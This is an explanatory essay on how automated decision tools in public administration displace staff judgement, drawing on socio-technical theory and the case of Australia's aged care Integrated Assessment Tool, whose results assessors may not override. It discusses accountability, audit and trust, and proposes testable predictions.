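# Automated decisions that displace staff judgement in public administration: trust, accountability and audit

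## Who decides when a public body automates a decision

Automated decision-making in public administration is the use of software to produce or propose the outcome of an administrative case, such as whether someone gets a benefit, how much care the state pays for, or how large a fine is. Any software that does this is a decision tool, whether it applies fixed rules or a model learned from data.

The practice is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. Some authorities have calculated personal income tax with simple coded rules since the 1970s, as Røhl (2022), in *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration*, points out. Røhl also cites the best available count, by the Swedish National Audit Office, which estimated that 13 national agencies made 137 million automated decisions in 2019, 121 million of them with no human involvement. (Nobody seems to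 know how many decisions those agencies made in total, so the share is unclear.)

When a statute contains a formula and software does the calculation, an official has little left to decide. It is harder to say who decides when someone is legally supposed to weigh a person's circumstances and a tool has already produced an answer.

### One application for home care

In an invented example, Mrs Hale, who is 81, asks her regional care agency for help at home. An assessor visits and fills in a form on a tablet about whether she can dress herself, cook and get up the stairs. The software turns the answers into points, adds them up and returns level 3 out of 6, which pays for seven hours of help a week. The assessor also learns that Mrs Hale's daughter, who cooks for her every evening, is moving abroad next month, but the form has no field for this.

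| Step | What happens | Who could change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | The assessor records the answers | The assessor, but only through the answers |
| Calculation | The tool computes the level | Nobody on the case; the agency can change the rules, for all applicants at once |
| Decision | A delegate issues the level | The delegate, if both the law and the software let her enter another level |
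| Letter | The agency sends Mrs Hale the level and the reasons | Nobody, though the letter tells her how to seek review |
| Internal review | A second official looks at the case afresh | The reviewer, unless the tool's result binds him too |
| Tribunal | An independent panel hears an appeal | The tribunal, within the powers its statute grants |
| Audit | An outside examiner samples files, perhaps years later | Nobody directly; the auditor reports to people who can act |

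The delegate is the official to whom the law or an agency head has given the power to make the decision. She has something to decide only if she has discretion, the legal power to choose between outcomes after weighing the circumstances of the case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, lists the usual signs of discretion in a statute: the word "may", a range of options, or a broad standard such as a "fit and proper person". The decision-maker then chooses how much each fact should count, so the facts alone don't settle the decision. In the home care case, the delegate can weigh the daughter's departure if the statute reads "the delegate may approve a higher level where circumstances warrant it", but not if it reads "the level is the one that corresponds to the points total".

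An override occurs when a member of staff replaces the tool's result with another. A result is binding when the staff handling the case have no power to change it. Internal review and the tribunal are a different kind of safeguard, called an escalation pathway, in which a disputed result goes to a separate reviewer. This does not help an applicant who assumes the computer is right and never disputes the result.

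Mrs Hale's tool is rule-based. Someone decided that needing help to dress is worth four points, and anyone with the list can redo the sum by hand. A learned model gets its weights from past cases. It might use the records of ten thousand earlier applicants to estimate how many hours people like Mrs Hale went on to use, and no official would have chosen what any single answer is worth.

Some learned models are readable and leave the final decision to staff, while some of the most rigid tools on record consist only of coded rules. Veale (2017), in *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning in public bodies. Tax agencies with the skills to build neural networks often chose simpler learned models because they could explain these to colleagues. The British and Dutch prison systems publish the weights of the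 models they use to predict reoffending. One regional police department told Veale that professional judgement always overrides its models. In a national policing programme, however, helicopter pilots had to fly where a learned model directed them, and were reluctant to use it.

### Four ways a tool displaces judgement

A tool can take the choice away from Mrs Hale's delegate in four ways. These can be hard to tell apart from the file alone, because in each case the file shows the tool's level above the delegate's name.

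An automated system most plainly displaces staff judgement when its result is binding. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes one example, Dutch speeding fines, in detail. Until 1990 a public prosecutor could reduce a fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. Then the Netherlands moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and built a rule-based system to issue the fines. After that, going 15 kilometres an hour over the limit cost a fixed amount whatever the circumstances, and the prosecutor could no longer reduce the fine for a missing sign. Australia's aged care assessors also use a tool whose result they may not override.

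In the second way, the law gives staff a choice, but the workflow omits the step where they would make it. Mrs Hale's delegate may have the right to approve level 4, but the software goes straight from the calculation to the letter. Something similar happened in Australia, where an automated process cancelled job seekers' income support without anyone considering their circumstances, according to *Automation*, the International Ombudsman Institute's August 2025 notice of an investigation report. A legislature can decide that a points total settles the level, but an agency whose software skips a choice the legislature created may be unable to defend the resulting decisions in law.

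Sometimes an official can still override the system, but doing so takes much more work than accepting its output. Accepting level 3 takes the delegate one click, while entering level 4 takes a written justification, a supervisor's approval and twenty minutes that she doesn't have. She still has the legal power to choose level 4 but rarely uses it. This is roughly what one would expect from the classic account of front-line officials. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) argues that staff with large caseloads and inadequate resources develop shortcuts to get through the work.

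Last, staff may accept results out of habit. After seeing two hundred levels that looked right, the delegate stops checking them. This habit reflects automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result even when other information shows that it is wrong. Bovens and Zouridis give an early case from the Dutch student grants office, where a rule-based system proposed each decision. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice "they merely pressed a button" to accept the system's proposal.

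That case is weaker evidence of habit than it first appears. The office had by then standardised so much of the assessment that officials may have had little left to disagree with, and they do nothing wrong by accepting a correct result. Better evidence comes from a study of rule-based expert systems by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, reported in a footnote of the same article. Most of the errors they found arose where the system covered only part of the decision and civil servants still relied on it too heavily.

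### From front-line staff to system designers

All this matters more if front-line officials were already shaping outcomes, as Lipsky argued they were. His "street-level bureaucrats" are public employees, such as teachers, police officers, welfare workers and judges, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial freedom in how they do the job. Legislatures and senior managers set benefit levels and categories of eligibility, but the rules are often so numerous and contradictory that staff can only apply them selectively. Their individual decisions add up to what the agency does, and in that sense they make policy as well as carry it out.

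Lipsky gives three reasons why writing tighter rules tends to fail. First, many situations are too complicated to reduce to a programme. Second, some situations call for a response to the person, which the public wants as well as impartiality. Third, the freedom to judge supports the worker's self-respect and the client's belief that the worker can help, which makes the service more legitimate.

His example from Boston shows how hard it was to remove this freedom through written rules. In 1968 the city's housing authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its projects, told staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Anyone who refused went to the bottom of the waiting list. The plan did not work. Staff who wanted to protect their favoured applicants, mostly elderly white tenants, coached them on how to qualify as emergencies. They also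 found some files promptly while others stayed lost.

The Boston staff had no legal power to choose who lived where, but they had practical leeway and used it to discriminate. The word "discretion" often covers both. Hupe's *Dimensions of Discretion* (2013) treats it as a multifaceted concept that legal scholars and other disciplines approach differently. The distinction between legal power and practical leeway matters here because software can remove the leeway without changing who holds the legal power.

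Bovens and Zouridis traced that change through the Dutch grants office. Officials in its early decades judged each student's case personally, sometimes kindly and sometimes not. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that he could pay for his own education. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions, but automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, which left officials less discretion. A new statute in 1986 set out the assessment in detail. Clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials who had allocated grants, and the computer produced the decision. A person looked at the case only if the student lodged a formal objection. By the late 1990s students were entering their own data, and the clerks' jobs were disappearing too.

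Bovens and Zouridis call these stages the street-level, the screen-level and the system-level bureaucracy. Their central claim is that choice moved across these stages to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who turn a statute into code. To write that code, they must decide what a vague term means and which definition of income to use. These are policy choices, and they can be legally wrong. The designers of the Dutch grants system coded one reading of the rules on student travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected it.

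The designers' power is practical. No statute names the person who decided that needing help with cooking is worth two points. In Mrs Hale's case, the designer has made most of the choice, although the delegate holds the legal power to make it.

Automation also changes how exceptions work. As Dedyaev (2026) argues in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, front-line officials could soften a rule in an individual case, but softening a coded rule requires someone to redesign the system. An assessor with a paper form could have written "daughter leaving in May" in the margin and recommended level 4. With the tool, the agency has to add a field, decide how much weight to give it, test the change and release it, and Mrs Hale has to cook for herself in the meantime. The new rule then applies to everyone whose relative moves away, including people who don't need the extra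 hours.

Bovens and Zouridis acknowledge that this rigidity has benefits. An expert system's decision is not swayed by seeing that someone came by car. They cite research by Groothuis and Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system supported the whole decision. But they worry that a system that ignores circumstances can become arbitrary in a new way, through excessive rigidity instead of bias.

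Bovens and Zouridis's argument rests mainly on two Dutch cases, and they limit it to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework. They expect the shift mostly where the law has an if/then structure, and leave open whether it would occur in teaching, nursing or policing. Home care falls between these two kinds of work. Whether Mrs Hale can climb the stairs is close to a fact that can be coded, but how much help she needs once her daughter has gone is a judgement that the person who writes the points table has to guess at in advance.

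### What the agency must be able to show

Administrative decisions carry legal duties that most business decisions do not, and those duties apply whether a person or a tool does the work. The list below follows Australian federal guidance from the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, whose *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) is written for officials who commission new legislation. Details differ between countries.

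- The agency needs legal authority for the decision, and the person who makes it must hold the power to do so. If the system itself makes the decision, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel wants express authority in legislation, plus a named position, often the minister or the head of the department, with ultimate responsibility. The law then usually treats the system's decision as that person's own.
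- The decision-maker must take account of the considerations that the statute makes relevant and leave out those it does not. Where the statute grants discretion, applying preset criteria inflexibly can "fetter" it, which makes the decision open to challenge.
- The person affected should get reasons in plain English: the findings of fact, how the decision-maker weighed the evidence, why this outcome and not another. A printout of the result is not enough.
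- Records must show each step, including who held which delegation and, where staff exercised judgement, what their reasoning was. For a backdated decision the agency may also have to run the version of the rules that applied at the time.
- Mrs Hale must be able to dispute the level, inside the agency and outside it.
- An auditor must be able to follow the path from the law, through the coded rules and the facts, to the level she received.

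An agency has audit readiness if it can do the last of these for each decision from its own records. The duties depend on one another. If the assessor had nowhere to record the daughter's departure, the delegate cannot weigh it, the letter will omit it, and an auditor who later checks the file against the points table will find no error.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives a narrow meaning to accountability, a word that people use for almost any virtue in government. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Those consequences need not come from the forum itself. Many audit offices and ombudsmen can only expose a fault and recommend a remedy, and parliament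 then puts pressure on the minister. Under this definition, neither a complete file nor transparency is enough, since an agency can keep full records and publish its whole points table without any particular body having to examine them.

If Mrs Hale appeals, the delegate is the actor and the tribunal is the forum. The delegate must justify level 3. If she can say only that the tool returned it, the tribunal learns who signed the decision but very little about the reasons for it. The designer who set cooking at two points could probably explain, but he has no obligation to appear and faces no consequences for a poor answer, so he is not accountable to the tribunal under Bovens's definition.

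## What socio-technical theory predicts

Mrs Hale's assessor knew something important but had nowhere to record it. Socio-technical theory, a body of research on how people and technology work together in organisations, suggests that this kind of gap harms more than one applicant. The theory began in British coal mines around 1950, so applying it to home care requires some caution.

### What mechanisation did to mining teams

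Before British pits mechanised, small groups of miners did the whole job of getting coal and managed themselves. Machines made it possible to work a much longer stretch of coal, known as a longwall. Managers split the job across three shifts, gave each man one task, and left coordination to supervisors. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) reports first-hand that supervision became coercive, output failed to keep pace with mechanisation, absenteeism averaged 20% and men left for the factories.

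Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Tavistock Institute, a London research body, went back to his old colliery. The men on a new seam there had organised themselves differently, into groups that swapped jobs and shifts with very little supervision. Absence was low, accidents were rare and output was high.

Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper on ordinary longwall working became the founding text of the theory. Its main principle, according to Psych Safety's summary of *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, is that an organisation must optimise its technical and social systems jointly, with neither subordinate to the other. Until then, engineers had designed whatever organisation the machines seemed to require, and managers had assumed that better pay or friendlier supervision could make up for any harm to the workers. The new seam suggested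 that they could choose how to organise the work, and that the choice affected output as well as morale.

The divisional coal board stopped the research, arguing that self-managing groups might suit the short faces of that one seam but could never work a longwall. The objection was reasonable, because the seam differed from the rest of the pit in its technology as well as its organisation. A later study in Durham answered it. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwalls at neighbouring pits that used the same cutting technology. The "conventional" longwall had 14 separate groups, each paid for its own task. On the "composite" one, 41 men formed a single team, rotated the jobs among themselves and shared the pay equally.

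| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks per man, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Cycles behind schedule at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

(The output figures make no allowance for the conventional face's less efficient haulage.)

On the conventional face, one group's shortcuts and delays became another group's work. The cuttermen, who undercut the coal and earned by the yard, left some of it for the fillers to dig out. The fillers, who shovelled the coal onto a conveyor, often could not finish, partly because belts broke and tubs ran short. They left an average of 11% behind, which the pullers, who came on next, had to clear before moving the conveyor forward. Extra work of this kind took up a quarter of all the time at the face. The groups put up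 with it because management paid for it, and only management could correct a delay. On the composite face, the men expected to share the consequences, so they avoided leaving problems for the next shift.

This is good evidence that work organisation matters, but it comes from two coal faces, which the researchers chose as the most extreme examples of each type they had met. Pay may also explain some of the apparent effect of self-management, because the composite team shared one payment, 42% of which could depend on output.

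There is also some doubt about how far mechanisation itself was to blame for the loss of miners' group autonomy. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, conclude that this autonomy survived new machines and new payment systems, and ended only with full automation that included surveillance. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with Trist's account of group practices that disappeared as the pits mechanised, but it fits his broader claim that the same machinery can be used with quite different ways of working.

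### Principles for designing work

In 1976 Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock, condensed this research into nine design principles. *The story of socio-technical design* (Mumford, 2006) lists and explains them. Most concern the quality of jobs in general, but a few apply directly to decision tools.

Cherns's principle of minimal critical specification is that designers should specify what is essential and nothing more. This often means giving staff a clear objective and letting them decide how to reach it. A points table that fixes the value of every answer specifies much more than that.

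Another principle concerns variances, which are deviations from what should happen. If a variance can't be eliminated, the group that encounters it should control and solve it as close as possible to where it arises. In Mrs Hale's case, the variance is that her daughter's present help won't continue. The tool's result is based on the assumption that it will, and the assessor is the first to learn otherwise.

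Information should likewise go first to the people who need it to act. If the tribunal raises forty levels because relatives had moved away, the assessors and the designer need to hear about it directly, because a quarterly report to senior management does not help the assessor on her next visit.

Cherns's 1987 revision of the list includes a principle on power and authority, as described in Morita's (2007) Japanese history of the principles, *ソシオ・テクニカル・デザインの原則の展開と今日的意義*. It holds that people who are responsible for a piece of work should control the resources they need to do it. The delegate who must justify level 3 to a tribunal, but could not have entered level 4, has the responsibility without that control.

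Cherns argued for these principles on grounds of efficiency and reliability, according to Psych Safety's *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design*. That makes them easier to test than a claim about what workers deserve. If the principles are right, an agency that ignores them should make worse decisions.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge reached a related conclusion from the automation of industrial plants. Her paper *Ironies of automation* (1983) suggested that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator with whatever the designers failed to foresee. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes two further ironies from the paper. Designers may see operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them, yet designers' own errors can be a major source of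 trouble. Designers also automate what they can, so operators may be left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support in doing them.

The home care agency fits this description fairly well. Software weighs the evidence, while staff visit the home and sign the decision, mainly because nobody has found a way to automate the visit and the law requires a name. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits Bainbridge's paper, argues that designers treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of their systems would work without it. Such variation is useful when, for example, an assessor asks about the daughter even though the form doesn't require it.

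Bainbridge worried that plant operators would lack the skill or support to intervene well, but an operator who spots a fault usually has controls to deal with it. An assessor who must follow a tool's decision may have the skill to intervene but no way to do so.

Enid Mumford applied the theory to office work. From the 1960s she worked on the introduction of computer systems, at first mostly with clerical staff who handled invoices, stock and sales accounts. In her method, future users redesigned their own jobs and procedures before the system arrived, with systems analysts as technical advisers. One later project was XSEL, a rule-based expert system that helped sales staff at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders.

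Mumford's case for participation is partly democratic, because the people who have to live with a system should have a say in it. It is also practical, because companies wanted staff to accept new systems and use them effectively. *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD* explains a further reason, Cherns's principle of compatibility, which holds that an organisation can't become participative unless people help to design the jobs they will do. In the home care agency, an assessor in the design group could have reduced the designer's guesswork by pointing out that family carers move away, fall ill and die.

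Mumford also distinguishes groups that have both authority and the means to use it, such as a good information system, from groups that have only the authority. A delegate who may legally enter level 4, but whose file omits the daughter, has only the authority. The assessor knows about the daughter but has no authority. The two could make a sound decision together if the workflow did not separate them.

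### How an error disappears from the file

Suppose the tool's result is binding and level 3 is wrong for Mrs Hale. The assessor can't correct the error. An internal reviewer, and then the tribunal, can correct it, but only if Mrs Hale disputes the level. If she does, someone has to establish again what the assessor had already learned by talking with her.

The assessor's situation is only partly like that of the cuttermen, who could have taken more care but had little reason to. She has a reason to correct the level but can't. Her position is also worse in one respect, because nobody who reads Mrs Hale's file can see that a fact is missing from it, whereas the pullers could see the leftover coal when they came on shift.

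The second step concerns trust. The assessor would have chosen level 4 but has to defend level 3 to Mrs Hale, and perhaps to the daughter. *Two Types of Bureaucracy* by Adler and Borys (1996) describes a similar situation in machine shops where managers lock the control panels so that operators can't alter the programs. When something goes wrong, the operators must call a technician and bear the stress of the lost output. Adler and Borys argue that workers in this position will "inevitably" return management's distrust. That word is too strong for an article that is mainly theory with illustrations. The claim is also about trust in managers, and may not extend to trust in the machine.

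After the tenth case like this, the assessor may report the problem for a while and give up when nothing changes, just as Adler and Borys expect suggestions for improvement to stop in the locked machine shop. Or the assessor may learn which answers change the tool's result. If one more "needs help" answer would lift Mrs Hale to level 4, the assessor can record that Mrs Hale can't manage the stairs alone, which is nearly true on a bad day. This is input shaping: entering something other than one's honest assessment to get the result one thinks is right. Staff can do it out of prejudice as well as kindness. Boston's housing staff did much the same without a computer when they coached favoured applicants to qualify as emergencies.

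The file looks fine in both cases. If the assessor stays silent, the file omits the daughter. If the assessor adjusts the answers, Mrs Hale may get suitable care on the basis of a false record. Recalculating the points won't reveal either problem.

Adler and Borys describe a similar case at a company that had just won certification under ISO 9000, an international quality standard. Engineers wrote the procedures and workers signed them, which management said would provide an audit trail. Workers thought the signatures served to protect their superiors, and covert workarounds were common. The company therefore kept signed records for procedures that its staff often did not follow.

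These predictions apply to both coded rules and learned models, but probably not equally. Staff can work out a points table after a few dozen cases, so shaping should be easier with a rule-based tool. A learned model with hundreds of inputs is harder to steer, but it is also harder for the delegate to explain, which may damage trust more.

### Four predictions

The argument leads to four predictions that evidence could contradict. Each compares staff who must follow a tool's result with similar staff who can override a similar tool.

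1. On trust: staff under a binding result will trust the tool less, and their trust will fall further when they meet errors they can't correct. Equal or higher trust under the binding tool would count against this. So would trust that depended only on the tool's accuracy.
2. On error reporting: staff under a binding result will report a smaller share of the errors they notice, and more errors will first come to light at review or appeal. A steady or higher share of reported errors would count against this.
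3. On input shaping: staff under a binding result will more often adjust what they enter to get the outcome they want. Signs would include scores that cluster just above a threshold, or answers that a second assessor can't reproduce. The prediction fails if recorded answers match independent reassessments, or if shaping is just as common where staff can override.
4. On audit failure: audits that check the agency's records against its rules will miss more wrong decisions where the result is binding. If such audits find about as many wrong decisions as a fresh assessment of the same people would, or if they do no better where staff can override, the prediction fails.

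Some of these predictions are hard to test. A low number of error reports may mean that there are few errors, so testing prediction 2 requires an independent count of errors. It is also plausible that, contrary to prediction 2, staff who can't fix an error themselves report more, because reporting is all they can do. To test prediction 1, researchers have to ask staff what they think of the tool, because staff who have no choice may use it whether or not they trust it.

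Comparing agencies can also mislead. An agency may have made its tool binding because its staff were already inconsistent or distrustful. The most useful evidence would come from studying one agency before and after it removed or restored the power to override, or from an experiment that assigned some staff a binding tool and others a tool they could override.

### Research on government AI

Recent work on AI in government often uses socio-technical language, but much of it was not designed to test predictions like these. *AI-augmented government transformation* (Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and Janssen, 2025) combines a conceptual framework, which treats a public body as a social and a technical system that affect each other, with interviews about what has to change when a public body adopts AI. The interviews are evidence of what experts think agencies need, but they do not measure whether staff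 trust a tool or report its errors.

Tangi and colleagues also discuss the "algorithmic digital cage", an idea from Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe (2022) that algorithms can come to control civil servants and the systems around them. The harm appears when the algorithm doesn't match reality. Mrs Hale's case fits this description, but the concept doesn't establish how often cages occur or what staff do inside them.

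*Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025), a review of 21 empirical studies, provides more direct evidence. It identified 75 measures that public bodies had taken to govern AI responsibly, such as training, ethics boards and audits, and traced what followed in each setting. In 16 cases, measures inside the organisation, such as training and new roles, produced accountability gaps by eroding professional discretion and leaving roles poorly matched, roughly as Cherns's principle on power and authority would predict.

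The findings on audits bear on prediction 4, though only three of the studies covered them. Audits supported accountability where regulation was strong and the agency had the capacity to respond. In a fragmented organisation, they became what Gagua and colleagues call symbolic compliance, where outsiders could see more but accountability did not improve. This gives some support to the idea that an agency can pass an audit without being answerable for its decisions, but it doesn't show that a binding result was the cause.

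The numbers in the review also need caution. They are counts of themes the reviewers coded, not failure rates. The original studies rarely explained why a measure had worked or failed, so the reviewers had to infer the reasons. Nine of the 21 studies came from Scandinavia. The review was also limited to AI, although it included a study of Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used simple coded rules to calculate supposed welfare debts.

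### Objections to the theory

One objection is that a theory based on coal mining applies poorly to benefits administration. Some of the theory's founders also questioned how widely it applied. Trist reports that Fred Emery, a Tavistock colleague, wanted to reserve the term "socio-technical" for organisations that depend directly on material means for their output, rather than those that mainly regulate values, interests or social structure. A benefits agency arguably does some of both. The work also differs in feedback, since miners knew by the end of the shift whether the coal was out, whereas an assessor may never learn whether seven hours of help was enough.

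Mumford's projects in offices, banks and hospitals are the best reply, and an agency that processes forms with software looks more like one of her sites than like a ministry debating values. But she ran many of these projects herself and judged their success, and much of the mining evidence also came from researchers who wanted the new methods to spread. Much of the favourable evidence came from workplaces that had agreed to take part. By Mumford's own account, few companies' attempts succeeded in the long term, and interest faded in the 1980s as labour shortages ended and firms cut costs. This record doesn't refute the theory, since an organisation can accept the results and still decline to act on them, as the National Coal Board did with the Durham results.

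The complaint that the theory can explain anything is harder to answer. Trist wrote that performance and job satisfaction depend on the "goodness of fit" between people and equipment. Unless researchers assess fit separately from these outcomes, they can attribute any success or failure to it. The review by Gagua and colleagues has a milder version of this problem. It found that the same measure could succeed in one setting and fail in another, which is useful but compatible with nearly any theory that takes context seriously.

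The four predictions are an attempt to make the theory specific, but they leave some outcomes open. Staff who shape their inputs have less need to report errors, so predictions 2 and 3 could trade off against each other, and it is unclear from the theory which response will be more common. But if staff under a binding tool reported errors freely and entered honest answers, the theory's explanation for hidden errors would fail, even if those staff disliked the tool.

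Research on formal rules gives another reason to doubt prediction 1. Adler and Borys review studies with conflicting results. One study linked more formal rules to lower job satisfaction among social service workers, but studies of other occupations found that rules reduced alienation by clarifying what people were supposed to do. An assessor might like a binding result because she would no longer have to refuse an extra hour of help in her own name.

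The most serious difficulty comes from public law. Cherns wanted designers to leave as much as possible to the people doing the work, but a legislature may want the opposite, so that two people with the same needs get the same care whoever visits them. The Boston housing office shows what staff can do with their discretion. An assessor's discretion affects Mrs Hale and every other applicant, whereas the miners' discretion mostly affected themselves and their employer.

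Cherns's rule also requires designers to specify what is essential, which helps a little. In a benefits system, equal treatment under the statute may make a great deal essential. Adler and Borys offer a better reply, that tight rules can still be open to correction by staff. At NUMMI, a California car plant that used Toyota's methods, workers and supervisors together timed and documented each job in great detail. When someone departed from the method, the plant took it as a sign that either the worker needed training or the method needed revision.

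That works well for improving the rules but less well for the person whose case exposed the fault. Mrs Hale needs someone to cook her dinner in May, and a better points table next year will come too late. If the points total settles the level by statute, the agency can't let the assessor choose level 4, so Cherns's principle of minimal specification has to give way. His principles about variances and information are easier to follow, because a statute that fixes the level doesn't usually stop the assessor from recording that the daughter is leaving, or the agency from reading it.

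## A tool assessors may not overrule: Australia's aged care assessments

The closest real counterpart to Mrs Hale's case is Support at Home, the programme through which the Australian government has subsidised older people's home care since 1 November 2025. An assessor fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), an algorithm turns the answers into a funding level, and neither the assessor nor the delegate who issues the decision may choose a different one. Within a year the tool had led to an Ombudsman's investigation, a Senate inquiry, a bill to restore the power to override it and the release of internal emails. Outsiders can therefore follow in unusual detail how the result became binding, but nobody seems to have measured how often it is wrong.

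### How the answers become a funding level

The assessor meets the person at home or talks to them by phone. Officials told a Senate hearing in early 2026 that about 24% of assessments happen by phone and that a complex assessment can take three hours, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Besides the standard questions, the assessor can use up to 11 clinically validated instruments, such as short tests of mobility, memory, continence or depression.

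The answers feed an algorithm with three layers, according to internal documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The first layer rates what the person can do. The second rates how well current arrangements meet the person's needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make one person's case more complex than that of someone with the same abilities and help.

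The output is one of eight levels of ongoing support, a place in the entry-level Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or a finding that the person qualifies for neither. Each level has a quarterly budget, which is indexed every July (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Support at Home program classifications and budgets*, 2026).

A separate algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how soon the full budget arrives. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home the new priority system and funding allocation* (2025), people in the urgent category always get full funding, while others may first get an interim 60%. A wrong priority can do as much harm as a wrong level. In June 2026, SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) reported that the system had rated a man a low priority before he died, and that the government had quietly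 begun a rapid review of the algorithm.

The department objects to calling the tool AI and prefers "classification algorithm", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. The article adds that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets out the criteria for the eight levels. *Aged care single assessment system*, an entry in the Australian National Audit Office's list of possible audits, describes the algorithm as rules-based.

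That is right for most of the tool but perhaps not all of it. In an email of 19 October 2025, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released, an official explained that the Rules set out only the first two layers. The third consists of regression equations, which give each factor a weight. Statisticians normally estimate these weights from past cases. The IAT therefore looks like a hybrid of coded rules, which anyone can read in the legislation, and a simple learned model, which the public could not see until October 2026.

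Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. The Medical Republic reported that Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary at the department, told the Senate hearing the notes were "not in any sense meaningless", because they help the assessor write a support plan once the level is known. Mrs Hale's assessor could write that the daughter is leaving in May. The note might change how Mrs Hale spends her seven hours, but she would still get seven. The second layer might even count against her if it treats cooking as a need her daughter already meets. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that Craig Gear, who runs the Older Persons Advocacy Network, has asked for changes that reflect how a person's circumstances shift over time.

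### How the result became binding

Work on the IAT began in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors used it on actors playing older people. Atkinson told the hearing that assessors could override the result during that trial.

A larger trial began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 real assessments over three months. The department wanted to use the data to build a new way of classifying people, and it hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to check whether the data were good enough. Taylor Fry's review, one of the documents the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released, covers the data but not the model.

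The data had gaps. Assessors used each of the two incontinence scales and the depression scale in fewer than 3% of the 22,002 cases, or at most about 660 people, probably because few people met the criteria for them. That may be enough to learn something about incontinence, but it is a small sample for working out how incontinence combines with other problems. Assessors also rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

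Taylor Fry judged the data mainly for a system that would "operate alongside funding assessments rather than determine funding directly" in 2024–25, and considered it prudent to run such a system for a period before using it to determine funding. It expected substantial testing first, and expected the results to inform how far a human decision-maker kept final responsibility. It wrote that its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove that person, and it urged the department not to rely on its opinion alone. The review is therefore not evidence for removing the override, though it doesn't show that removing it was a mistake.

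Exactly when the government decided to remove the override is unclear. The Senate hearing was told that it did so in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. But when senators asked officials directly, Greg Pugh, head of the department's home support division, linked the budget to the decision to use an algorithm, and said only that the decision on the override was "made by government". According to Liao, early guidance had promised assessors an override function. Officials were still exchanging emails about the wording in mid-October 2025, and the revised assessment manual was due out on 31 October, the day before the programme started.

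Under the manual, assessors could still use the override, but only to recommend a short-term pathway, such as restorative, end-of-life or transition care, or to recommend residential care for someone who was not also getting ongoing home support. They could not use it to move someone from level 3 to level 4. The override button stayed in the software, with a prompt for a reason, and the department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with the assessment organisations under their contracts.

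Officials had prepared a briefing for awkward questions. One entry began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement" and was followed by the question of how anyone would know that the algorithm was right. The suggested answer was that it was built on data from over 22,000 assessments. Taylor Fry had reviewed the same data but had not considered whether a human could safely be removed.

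When the change took effect, assessors had to restart assessments already under way, even those awaiting only the delegate's decision, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026).

The department argues that the delegate has the power to decide the level but no discretion, because section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024 requires the delegate to follow the criteria in the Rules, and section 81-10 of the Rules ties each level to set criteria. Senator Paul Scarr disputed this in Parliament, pointing out that section 81-10 doesn't mention overrides and that he had found the ban in a user guide (Scarr, 2026, *Senate Speech*). He sits on the committee that scrutinises such rules, and nobody had suggested to it that guidelines would stop assessors overruling the tool's result.

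Scarr's legal argument is weaker than the complaint about process. If a statute says that certain criteria produce a certain level, an official needs a legal power to depart from that level, and a statute that doesn't mention such a power does not usually grant it. A guide could not remove a power that the legislation had given, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged care assessment manual* (2026) includes a warning that it is not legal advice. The Ombudsman later interpreted the law as the department did. But Scarr has a point about Parliament, whose members may have let through the classification criteria without noticing that they were ending assessors' judgement over the result.

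### What is left for assessors and delegates

At the Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Atkinson called the role "a point of check and balance within the assessment". The delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. The assessor's decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers describe the person accurately.

A delegate who signs a level is therefore vouching for the answers, not the level itself. She could not justify the weights on appeal, because she did not choose them and could not look up the third layer's weights in the Rules.

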